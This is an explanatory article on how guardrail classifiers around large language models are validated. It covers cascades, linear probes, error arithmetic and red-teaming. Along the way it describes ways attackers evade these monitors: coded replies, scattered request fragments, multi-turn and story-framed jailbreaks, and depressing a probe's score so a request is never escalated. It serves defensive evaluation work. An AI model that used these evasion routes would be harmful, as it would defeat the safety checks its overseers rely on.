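# How guardrails for large language models are validated: cascaded classifiers, adversarial testing and policy review

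## What is a guardrail, and what does validating one have to show?

A guardrail is the set of classifiers and rules around a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) that block, reroute or flag exchanges a written policy forbids. Policies differ because the large AI developers worry most about help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, while a hospital or bank that builds on someone else's model will have its own concerns. Validating a guardrail means gathering evidence, before launch, that it works well enough to rely on. This takes more than one kind of test because guardrails fail in largely unrelated ways.

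### The parts

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the models usually do when people ask plainly, but some ways of prompting, called jailbreaks, get past a model's safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind monitors requests from outside the model because current methods of training refusals are not robust enough against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts kept out of training. The model refused 14% of them without classifiers around it and over 95% with them. Developers can also revise an outside classifier separately from the model. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions deliberately blocked. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules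 behind the biology classifier and retrained it, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026).

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, or another model's internal activations, for content the policy forbids. An input classifier reads the user's request. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still producing it, so that the guardrail can cut the answer off partway. An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got the model to reply in coded language, which a classifier that reads only the output cannot decode.

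The linear probe is the kind of guardrail that needs the least computation. It uses the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Since the model has to compute those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no extra work.

Most of these classifiers produce a score, and the guardrail acts only if the score exceeds a threshold. It may refuse the request, halt the answer or, for Fable 5, hand the request to a less capable model. The operator chooses the threshold. Cunningham's team set it for several of their systems so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An operator can also set the threshold low to leave a safety margin, so that the guardrail blocks some requests that are probably harmless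 but lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a wider margin for that model's cybersecurity classifiers than for any earlier launch.

With this many parts, a published result needs to identify which part it concerns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers, and describes them as measuring one layer of the company's defences. The scores are therefore evidence about the model's trained refusals, not about how well the classifiers work.

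### Counting the errors

Suppose a guardrail handles a million exchanges, and the policy forbids a thousand of them. The numbers here are invented.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Policy permits | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of forbidden exchanges that the guardrail catches, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The other 100 are misses. The false positive rate is the share of permitted exchanges that it wrongly flags, here 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%. The refusal rate is the share of all traffic that it blocks, rightly or wrongly, here 0.19%.

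Even with a false positive rate this low, more than half of the blocked exchanges were ones the policy permits, because permitted exchanges are so much more common. The refusal rate alone provides almost no evidence of safety, because a guardrail that caught no violations and blocked 1,899 harmless exchanges at random would have the same rate.

The refusal rate is still popular because operators can measure it directly on live traffic. They can also measure it before launch through a shadow deployment, in which the guardrail runs on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. To measure recall or the false positive rate, someone must first decide which exchanges the policy forbids. Nobody does that for millions of conversations, so testers use smaller labelled sets.

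Refusal rates and false positive rates get mixed up in practice. Cunningham's team ran their final system in shadow deployment for a month and reported that it flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which is a refusal rate. Anthropic's plain-language account of the same system gives the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries", which would be a false positive rate. The confusion matters little here. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than the refusal rate, and it may be much lower.

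### Layers and cascades

Developers combine classifiers in two ways that look alike on a diagram but fail differently. In a layered guardrail, any one of several checks can block an exchange. Sharma's team compare this to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where something gets through only if the holes line up. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its biology safeguards as this kind of stack. It is less worried about a single answer slipping past one layer because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need tailored help over many steps and would run into refusals or a ban along the way.

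In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and escalates some to a better classifier that uses more. Escalation sends an exchange for further checking rather than refusing it, and Anthropic compares this to passing a request up to a manager. If the first classifier fails to escalate a forbidden exchange, the second can't catch it.

Suppose two classifiers would each catch 900 of the thousand forbidden exchanges on their own. As layers, where either one can block an exchange, they catch at least 900 together, and all thousand if they never miss the same exchange. In a cascade, where both must flag an exchange to block it, they catch at most 900, and only 800 if they never miss the same exchange. But the cascade produces fewer false positives, because both classifiers have to make the same mistake before a harmless user gets a refusal.

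That advantage lets developers set the first-stage classifier's threshold low, so that it flags many harmless exchanges but misses few harmful ones. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate, which is the share of traffic that the first stage passes to the second. In the shadow deployment above, the rate was about 5.5%, so the probe escalated roughly 110 exchanges for every one the system would have refused. In the cascade that Kramár's team tested, by contrast, the probe also blocks exchanges outright when its score is very high, and the more compute-intensive model handles only those with intermediate scores.

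Developers adopted this design because of cost. Kramár's team note that checking every interaction with a second language model of comparable ability could double the expense of running the service. Smaller projects use the same design. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), for example, pairs a compact text classifier with an eight-billion-parameter model that receives only a fraction of the traffic.

Most real systems contain both layers and cascades. Fable 5's layers include trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse patterns, and any one of them can contain a cascade. A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase "two-stage protection" in a product description whether the second stage can catch what the first one misses.

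### Four claims

To justify deploying a guardrail, validation has to show that it catches what its policy prohibits, that it still does so under attack, that the policy prohibits the right things, and that people can still use the model for ordinary tasks.

A guardrail's measured detection rate depends on the examples used to test it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a content classifier from Meta, caught 85% of a curated set of violations, with 9% false positives. On AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI agent follows planted instructions it encounters while using its tools, the classifier caught 54%, with 10% false positives. Since the false positive rates are similar, a different threshold probably explains little of the drop. The classifier's categories of harmful content only partly match the rules an agent has to follow, so the 85% figure would mislead a company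 buying it for agents. Validation therefore needs labelled examples drawn from the policy the guardrail will enforce, and the classifier has to be tested at the threshold it will use in service.

Attackers look for the inputs that a guardrail misses. In red-teaming, testers try to defeat the safeguards before real attackers do. A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker adjusts to the system. OpenAI ran both kinds on GPT-6 Astra. In the adaptive version, attacker programs responded to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passed at a given number of attempts only if it resisted every one. Good results on fixed data don't guarantee good results against adaptive attacks. The best probes that Kramár's team built came close to Google's much more expensive Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro models at classifying cyberattack requests, but the team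 found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

Testers most fear a universal jailbreak, one that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain. Someone who finds one can use it to get help with one step after another, as if the safeguards were gone.

Testing a classifier cannot show that its policy is right, because the test examples are labelled according to that policy. If the policy leaves something out, a classifier that lets it through is still scored as correct. Reviewers therefore have to examine the policy surface, which is the full range of topics and actions the guardrail is meant to decide on, with its stated exclusions. Anthropic published such a document for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers in July 2026. It sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging.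 It also lists what the classifiers do not cover, including most fraud and scams, cheating in games and web scraping. Separate classifiers cover some of these. Because the document is public, anyone can dispute the policy itself, for example the decision to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), which security professionals do every day.

The safety margin affects how false positives are counted. It covers questions the developer would rather answer but has chosen to block. Anthropic counts these blocks as false positives. A tester who labelled examples by what the classifier was instructed to block would count them as correct and report a much lower false positive rate for the same guardrail. Readers can compare the two rates only if each is reported with its labelling rule.

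Two guardrails with the same recall can differ widely in how often they block ordinary users' harmless requests. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, a classifier family from Google, as filters for language models answering medical questions. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. On other material, however, *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrail models, found ShieldGemma models among the worst for blocking safe content. A guardrail's strictness seems to depend heavily on whose questions it receives. An operator probably learns more about this from a sample of its own traffic than from any public benchmark.

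An imaginary case shows how one of the four claims can be true when another is false. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot, and its policy forbids helping anyone get prescription medicines without a prescription.

Suppose the policy covers veterinary medicines, but the classifier's training data hardly mentioned them. A customer asks openly how to get a horse sedative without seeing a vet, and the chatbot explains. The red-teamers had found no bypass, but they had targeted only human medicines. The policy was sound, and ordinary customers had no complaints. Only a recall test that covered the whole policy would have shown that the classifier missed these requests.

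Suppose the chain fixes that problem, and the classifier now catches nearly every plain request for any medicine. A patient attacker who rephrases after each refusal still gets an answer on the twentieth try. However often the chain reruns the same test set, it will measure excellent recall and miss this weakness.

Or suppose the classifier also withstands the attacker, but the chain has since allowed the chatbot to change orders. The policy was written when the chatbot could only talk, so it has no rule about sending someone else's medicine to a new address. The classifier still passes every test because the test labels come from that policy.

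Finally, the chain could have a complete policy but a classifier that blocks any message naming a controlled medicine. The classifier would catch the forbidden requests, even if an attacker rephrased them, but it would also stop a patient with a valid prescription from asking whether to take the tablets with food. A day of shadow deployment would reveal this problem if someone checked which messages the classifier had flagged.

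## How does a cascade of classifiers work, and where can it miss?

Like a single classifier, a cascade can miss a forbidden request by misjudging it. It can also miss a request that its better classifier would have caught, because the first stage, which uses less compute, never passed it on. Testers can estimate how often this happens with simple arithmetic if they measure the right quantities.

### How the errors multiply

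Let $r_1$ be the first stage's recall, meaning the share of forbidden exchanges that it escalates. Let $r_2$ be the share of those escalated forbidden exchanges that the second stage flags. The cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so its recall is

$$R = r_1 \times r_2$$

Since $r_2$ is at most 1, the cascade's recall can't exceed the first stage's. False positives work the same way. If the first stage escalates a share $f_1$ of permitted exchanges, and the second stage wrongly flags a share $f_2$ of those, the cascade's false positive rate is

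$$F = f_1 \times f_2$$

In an invented example, a two-stage cascade screens a million exchanges, a hundred of them harmful. The first stage escalates 90% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage then flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| First stage escalates | 90 | 49,995 |
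| Second stage blocks | 81 | 500 |

The cascade's recall is 81% and its false positive rate is 0.05%. Ten of the 19 misses never reached the second stage, so even a perfect second stage would raise recall only to 90%.

To recover those ten, the operator has to lower the first stage's threshold. Suppose the first stage now escalates 98 of the harmful exchanges and 10% of the harmless ones. The second stage reads twice as many harmless exchanges as before, but it can't block more of them than it would if it read all the traffic. If it would wrongly block 1,000 in a million on its own, the cascade will wrongly block at most 1,000, however many the first stage escalates. If the first stage instead refused everything it flagged, it would turn away almost 100,000 harmless exchanges.

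Testers have to measure $r_2$ on forbidden exchanges that the first stage escalated, but published figures often come from other test data. In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and use tools, OpenAI reported a recall of 0.960 for the first tier and 0.838 for the second. The product, 0.80, isn't the system's recall, because the two tiers were tested on different tasks and data. The first tier only had to recognise whether a conversation was about biology, and OpenAI tested it on a sample resembling ordinary traffic. The second tier had to recognise dangerous biology, and its test set included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. The first tier might recognise dangerous requests as biology more often than it does average biology questions, or less often if an attacker has disguised the subject. Measuring the system's recall would require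 running one set of dangerous requests through both tiers in sequence.

Layers have a different formula because either one can block, so a forbidden exchange gets through two layers only if both miss it. If the first misses a share $m_1$ of forbidden exchanges and the second misses a share $m_2$ of what the first missed, the combined miss rate is $m_1 \times m_2$. The second layer's overall miss rate can be used for $m_2$ only if the two layers' errors are independent. In that case, two layers that each miss 10% let 1% through. If both layers miss the same exchanges, they let 10% through, the same as one layer alone.

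Independent errors therefore help layered systems, though they lower the recall of a cascade. Developers of layered systems try to make errors independent, which is why OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. Combining different kinds of classifier can also help. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier based on word counts with a small neural network and found that only 23% of their errors on familiar kinds of jailbreak overlapped. That figure probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker, who looks for inputs that both classifiers miss.

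The first stage of a cascade can also contain more than one classifier. For Astra, OpenAI runs several topic classifiers on every conversation, and any one of them can escalate it to a reasoning model that decides whether to block the response. Adding another topic classifier can raise $r_1$ but cannot lower it, though it also sends more conversations to the reasoning model.

### When the first stage is confidently wrong

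The formula for $R$ assumes that the first stage can only escalate an exchange or let it through. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe can also block a prompt by itself, and it defers to a language model only when the score falls between two thresholds. Recall then has two parts:

$$R = b_1 + e_1 \times r_2$$

Here $b_1$ is the share of forbidden prompts that the probe blocks by itself, $e_1$ is the share it defers to the language model, and $r_2$ is the language model's recall on the deferred prompts. The false positive rate has the same form, so the probe can now block a harmless prompt without the language model checking it.

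Kramár's team chose the thresholds by trying many pairs on validation data and plotting the error against the compute used. Widening the band between the thresholds reduced the error at first but eventually increased it, presumably because the language model began to reverse correct probe results. The best settings sent less than a tenth of the prompts to the language model, although the error bars for most settings overlap.

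Both designs rely on the first stage being right when it gives a very low score. Majhi and colleagues found this to be dangerous in GuardChain, a three-stage pipeline. A list of text patterns removes obvious attacks, then a decision-tree classifier scores the remaining prompts from 0 to 1, mostly by which words they contain. Prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.65 go on to a small neural network.

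The team trained the decision-tree classifier on jailbreaks from four public collections and tested the pipeline on five others. Without the neural network, the pipeline labelled 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks (72%) harmless. The new attacks used vocabulary that had barely appeared in training, and the classifier gave many of them confidently low scores instead of uncertain ones. Adding the neural network caught only 397 of the missed attacks.

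When the team ran the network on every prompt, it missed only about 80 attacks, so at least 1,800 attacks must have got through the full pipeline because they never reached the network. But it also flagged roughly 40 of the test's 100 harmless prompts, so sending it everything would have been hard on users. Widening the escalation band from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.478 to 0.573. Most of the missed attacks still scored below the band.

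A first stage could instead escalate the exchanges where a second opinion is most likely to help. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, define the value of escalating an input as

$$v = P_{\text{expert}} - P_{\text{probe}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct label, and the expert is the more expensive classifier. Nobody knows the correct label when a request arrives, so they train a second small probe to predict $v$. In one of their examples, a user asks how to damage someone's car, and the safety probe confidently rates the conversation as low-stakes. A rule that escalated the most uncertain fifth of each batch would have passed over this conversation, which ranked 100th of 128. The second probe escalated it.

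When up to 35% of inputs could be escalated to a strong expert, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating by uncertainty. The gain may not carry over to a production guardrail. About half of the test examples were high-stakes, whereas harmful requests are rare in real traffic, and nobody was trying to fool the probes. The second probe also reads the same activations as the first, so a disguised request that gets past one may also get past the other.

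Thresholds are another source of misses, because a threshold can perform better on the data used to choose it than on later data. Pona and colleagues ran 500 trials, each time randomly splitting about 1,600 labelled examples in half, then choosing a threshold on one half and checking it on the other. When they accepted any threshold that was at least 80% accurate on the first half, it missed that target on the second half in 43.6% of trials. Requiring thresholds to pass a formal statistical test cut this to 5.6%, but in about a third of trials no threshold passed. The test's guarantee also assumes that future inputs resemble the data used to choose the threshold, and attackers have a strong incentive to send inputs that don't.

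### What a cascade costs

Every exchange incurs the cost of the first stage, $c_1$. The escalated share $e$ also incurs the cost of the second stage, $c_2$. The average cost per exchange is therefore

$$C = c_1 + e \times c_2$$

Because harmful exchanges are so rare, the escalation rate is almost equal to the first stage's false positive rate. In the worked example, the first stage escalates 50,085 exchanges, and all but 90 are harmless. An operator who lowers the first threshold to catch more attacks will mostly send more harmless exchanges to the second stage.

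An escalated prompt runs through both classifiers, so its cost should include both. Majhi and colleagues estimate that GuardChain costs $3.58 per million prompts on the unfamiliar attacks, where it escalates 20.3% of prompts, but they charge each prompt only for the stage that settled it. The decision-tree classifier costs $2.77 per million prompts and the neural network $6.80, so the total should be $2.77 + 0.203 \times 6.80$, or about $4.15. This makes the cascade 39% cheaper than running the network on everything, instead of almost 50% cheaper as their estimate implies.

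The formula also reproduces a figure from Cunningham and colleagues, who built a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of $0.333 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.433$ units. The first stage accounts for $0.333/0.433$, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share they report. Escalating nothing would have reduced the total by less than a quarter, so any larger saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

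### Anthropic's four designs

That cascade was the third of four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. The figures below show how much computation each guardrail adds, scaled so that the oldest system's figure is 100.

| System | Classifiers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 |
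| Two-stage cascade | Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 |
| Production system | Linear probe, then an exchange classifier, with combined scores | 3.5 |

The last-generation system is layered, with an input classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and an even smaller output classifier. Coded replies got past the output classifier, and attackers got past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble.

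The exchange classifier closes part of that gap. It first assesses the request alone, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it. It caches its earlier computations so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. The team found that their input classifier could do this without special training. Because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers too, the system used 50% more compute than its predecessor, but red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query.

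The team built the two-stage cascade by fine-tuning the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 for the second stage and using an internal model about a third of that size for the first. They kept the 0.1% WildChat setting for the second stage but set the first stage's threshold much lower, so it flagged the vast majority of attacks saved from earlier red-teaming.

Compute fell from 150 to 27.8, a factor of 5.4, but the cascade accounts for only part of that reduction. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The compute formula gives a slightly different split. If the cascade uses 0.433 times as much compute as running its second stage on everything, then running the second stage on everything would take about 64, and the updated classifier and the cascade would each account for a factor of 2.3. Rounding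 in the published figures may explain some of the difference. Either way, a developer who adds a first stage that uses little compute to an existing classifier shouldn't expect a fivefold reduction.

In the production system, a linear probe replaces the small first-stage model and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the second stage would use 64 units of compute on all traffic, it uses 3.5 units on that 5.5%. The published figure for the whole system is also 3.5, which suggests that the probe adds too little compute to affect the total. The probe reads the activations of the model it protects, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, so developers have to train a new probe for each model.

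These numbers compare one guardrail with another, but operators may care more about how much a guardrail adds to the cost of running the model it protects. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% if it were protecting Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of its classifiers. The percentage would be higher for a model that is cheaper to run, because the second-stage classifier costs the same whichever model it guards.

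### Combining the two scores

In the simplest cascade, the second stage has the final say on whatever it receives. The production system instead combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, a score on a scale where zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful and higher numbers mean it is more likely to be. Suppose, for illustration, that the system blocks when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed. If the probe gives −2 and the classifier gives 2, the final score is −0.2 and the exchange goes through, though the classifier alone would have blocked it. (The probe can escalate an exchange with a negative score because the threshold for escalation is lower than the threshold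 for blocking.)

Each extra point from the probe therefore lowers the classifier score needed for a block by $0.55/0.45$, or about 1.2 points. In the recall formula, $r_2$ is now the recall of the combined score on escalated exchanges. The system can catch an attack that the second classifier alone would miss, but it still can't catch one that the probe fails to escalate.

Combining two classifiers' scores helps when the classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either alone. The team chose the best weights using the same attacks they tested on, which tends to inflate results, but equal weights did almost as well.

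Averaging is a disadvantage when the second classifier (the expert) is much better than the first (the probe). Pona and colleagues show that replacing the probe's probability with the expert's changes the probability of the correct label by $v$, while averaging the two changes it by only $v/2$. Averaging therefore halves both the benefit of a good correction and the damage from a bad one. They tested this with an expert that was usually worse than the probe. Averaging kept the expert from making the system worse, but the operator still had to pay for every call to the expert.

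With a weighted score, the probe can also cause a miss at two points. An attacker who lowers the probe's score makes escalation less likely, and if the exchange is escalated anyway, the low score still counts for 55% of the result. Testing the second-stage classifier by itself would not reveal this. A developer who replaces a classifier also can't keep the old weights and thresholds, because they were chosen for the old classifier and the new one's scores may run higher or lower.

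### How the probe works

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of activations. The probe joins the lists from all the layers into one, $a_t$ for the token at position $t$, and computes

$$z_t = W \cdot a_t + b$$

where training determines the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for an example model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

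The probe has to score every token while the model is still writing, so that the guardrail can stop a harmful answer partway. This is hard to train because each training example has only one label, a score that a larger classifier gave after reading the whole exchange, and that label doesn't show where the harmful part begins.

Isolated spikes are one problem. A single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless answer, and in a streaming system one flag is enough to interrupt the user. During training, the team therefore average each score with the previous 15:

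$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores 8 and its 15 neighbours score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the probe raises no alarm. Of the window lengths the team tried, about 16 tokens worked best. In deployment, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running average so that older scores gradually fade. This stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

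The other problem is that a harmful exchange can have a harmless opening. Two conversations might begin with the same chemistry question, with only one going on to discuss making a weapon. If training counts every token equally, the shared opening is labelled harmless in one example and harmful in the other, so the probe learns to give it about a 50% chance of being harmful. A guardrail using that probe would treat every ordinary chemistry question as possibly harmful.

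Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the penalty for wrong scores that training tries to reduce, and here the positions with the highest scores count most:

$$L = \sum_t u_t \,\ell(y, \bar{z}_t), \qquad u_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label for the whole exchange, $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and $u_t$ is the weight on position $t$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the team set it to 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The last position gets more than 99% of the weight, so rating the first two positions harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's total penalty.

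In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on any confident false alarm. This suits streaming, where a single false alarm can cut off the rest of the answer. The weights always add up to 1, so if the probe rates every part of a harmful exchange as harmless, training still penalizes it, mostly at the position it gave the highest harm score. Smoothing and weighting each made the probe better at catching attacks, and using both worked best.

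The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has a different version of this problem because its probes read only the user's prompt, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Averaging over the whole prompt would hide a short harmful passage. The probe they used in most of their experiments takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the prompt's score.

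Smoothing delays detection. If an answer turns harmful and the token scores jump from −2 to 4, a 16-token average becomes positive only at the sixth harmful token. A delay of a few words may not matter much, but if the probe flags an answer late, the user keeps everything the model has already written. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on saved jailbreaks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

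The second stage also takes time. In higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI pauses the answer when a classifier reading the model's activations flags it. A separate check then determines whether to resume or block the answer. The pause stops more text from reaching the user during the check, but the user may already have read part of the answer.

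## Does a cheaper classifier change what is caught?

On saved attacks, a cheap classifier often catches about as many forbidden exchanges as an expensive one, though it may not catch the same ones. Many published comparisons also don't make clear whether one classifier is better or just stricter. Testers can check both before launch with labelled examples. A cascade also needs a check on live traffic, because the expensive classifier never checks what the first stage lets through.

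### Matching the false positives

Kramár and colleagues tested three Gemini 2.5 models as classifiers of cyberattack requests: Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, the most expensive. Flash missed fewer short attack requests than Pro (8.6% compared with 16.0%) but wrongly flagged more harmless cybersecurity questions (14.1% compared with 6.7%). Pro may be just as good as Flash at telling the two kinds of request apart, and miss more attacks only because it flags fewer requests of both kinds.

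A classifier can catch more forbidden exchanges simply by flagging more exchanges overall. To control for this, testers run both classifiers on the same harmless exchanges and set each threshold so that both wrongly flag the same share, such as 0.1%. They then compare recall, the share of forbidden exchanges each classifier catches, on the same set of forbidden exchanges.

The Gemini models output only yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust. A tester can then adjust the other classifier, for example by setting a probe's threshold so that its false positive rate equals Flash's. Kramár's team instead chose the probes' thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. This is a sensible way to choose a product, but it left the probes and the Gemini models with different false positive rates. The probe the team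 selected for further work flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, while Flash flagged 0.3%.

Calibrating at such low rates takes a lot of harmless data. A classifier that flags 10 of 10,000 harmless exchanges has a measured rate of 0.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. The true rates of two classifiers matched on that sample might differ by a factor of two or more. With 100 flags in 100,000 exchanges, the plausible range narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

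The harmless exchanges also need to resemble the traffic the guardrail will screen. Cunningham and colleagues set both their last-generation system and their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of conversations. In its first week in production, the older system refused 0.073% of traffic, nearly twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

Testers must also decide which false positive rate to match. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to recognise conversations that could have serious real-world consequences. These include ordinary requests for medical advice, which a guardrail would not forbid. The probes used about a millionth of the compute of the language models that the team compared them with.

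The team's main measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The probes averaged above 0.91 on data unlike their training examples, about as good as medium-sized language models. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model 55%. The probes did much better at false positive rates of 20% to 40%.

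AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would be useless for blocking. McKenzie's team concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. A probe could still work as a first stage, where a false positive only leads to another check. The classifiers should therefore be compared at the false positive rates they will run at, which may be fifty times higher for a first stage than for a classifier that blocks.

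### Comparing the misses

Once two classifiers have the same false positive rate, testers can run both on the same forbidden exchanges and look at the cases where they disagree. In an invented example, each catches 900 of 1,000 exchanges.

| Kind of exchange | Total | Both catch | Only expensive catches | Only cheap catches | Neither catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English | 600 | 550 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
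| Long, in English | 200 | 165 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| In other languages | 100 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| In coded language | 100 | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both classifiers have a recall of 90%, but they disagree on 100 exchanges. In languages other than English, the expensive classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and the cheaper one catches 60%, which makes the cheaper one four times as likely to miss a harmful request. It makes up for this by catching more short English requests, so an operator who looked only at overall recall would wrongly conclude that switching classifiers changes nothing.

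McNemar's test can help determine whether a difference between two classifiers is real. It counts only the exchanges on which they disagree. If the classifiers are equally good, each disagreement should be as likely to favour one as the other. In the other-language group, all 30 disagreements favour the expensive classifier, which would almost never happen by chance. With only three disagreements, all three would favour the same classifier by chance a quarter of the time. Testers who compare misses by harm type, language, length and kind of attack therefore need enough examples in each group. If they make many comparisons, a few will probably look significant by chance, so they should confirm any surprising gap on new examples.

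A significance test can't make up for a lack of calibration. Majhi and colleagues ran PromptGuard, a small jailbreak detector from Meta, and the neural network from their GuardChain pipeline on 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. Only PromptGuard was right on 81 prompts, and only the network was right on 59, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. But PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt. The figures imply that 58 of the 59 prompts only the network got right were harmless, while the 81 only PromptGuard got right were attacks. The two classifiers were about equally accurate only because the test set contained so few harmless prompts.

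The results from Kramár's team include a real case of equal averages on one kind of attack and large differences on others:

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
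| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |

A tester who used only the short requests would have judged the two classifiers equal. Across the other kinds of attack, the probe misses fewer than Flash on two and about twice as many on two others. Their false positive rates differ, but strictness alone can't explain this pattern, because lowering the probe's threshold would reduce its misses on every kind of attack. Replacing Flash with the probe would probably make known jailbreaks harder to use, but it would also make it easier to approach a forbidden subject gradually.

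Prompt length made the largest difference. Another of the team's probes, trained only on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Classifiers that use more compute can have the same weakness. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models, missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones. One probe design caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Testers therefore need to break down both misses and false positives by prompt length.

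Some of these groups are small. The percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the set evidently contained 61 conversations. The probe flagged 7 of them and Flash flagged 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A classifier's error also depends on the random starting point of its training. Kramár's team trained each probe design 100 times from different starting points and kept the copy that did best on validation data. This lowered the weighted error on the test data by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical copy. That is more than the 0.6-point gap between the selected probe's error (2.64%) and Flash's (2.04%). If a team trains only one copy of each classifier, the difference it measures may therefore come from the random starting points.

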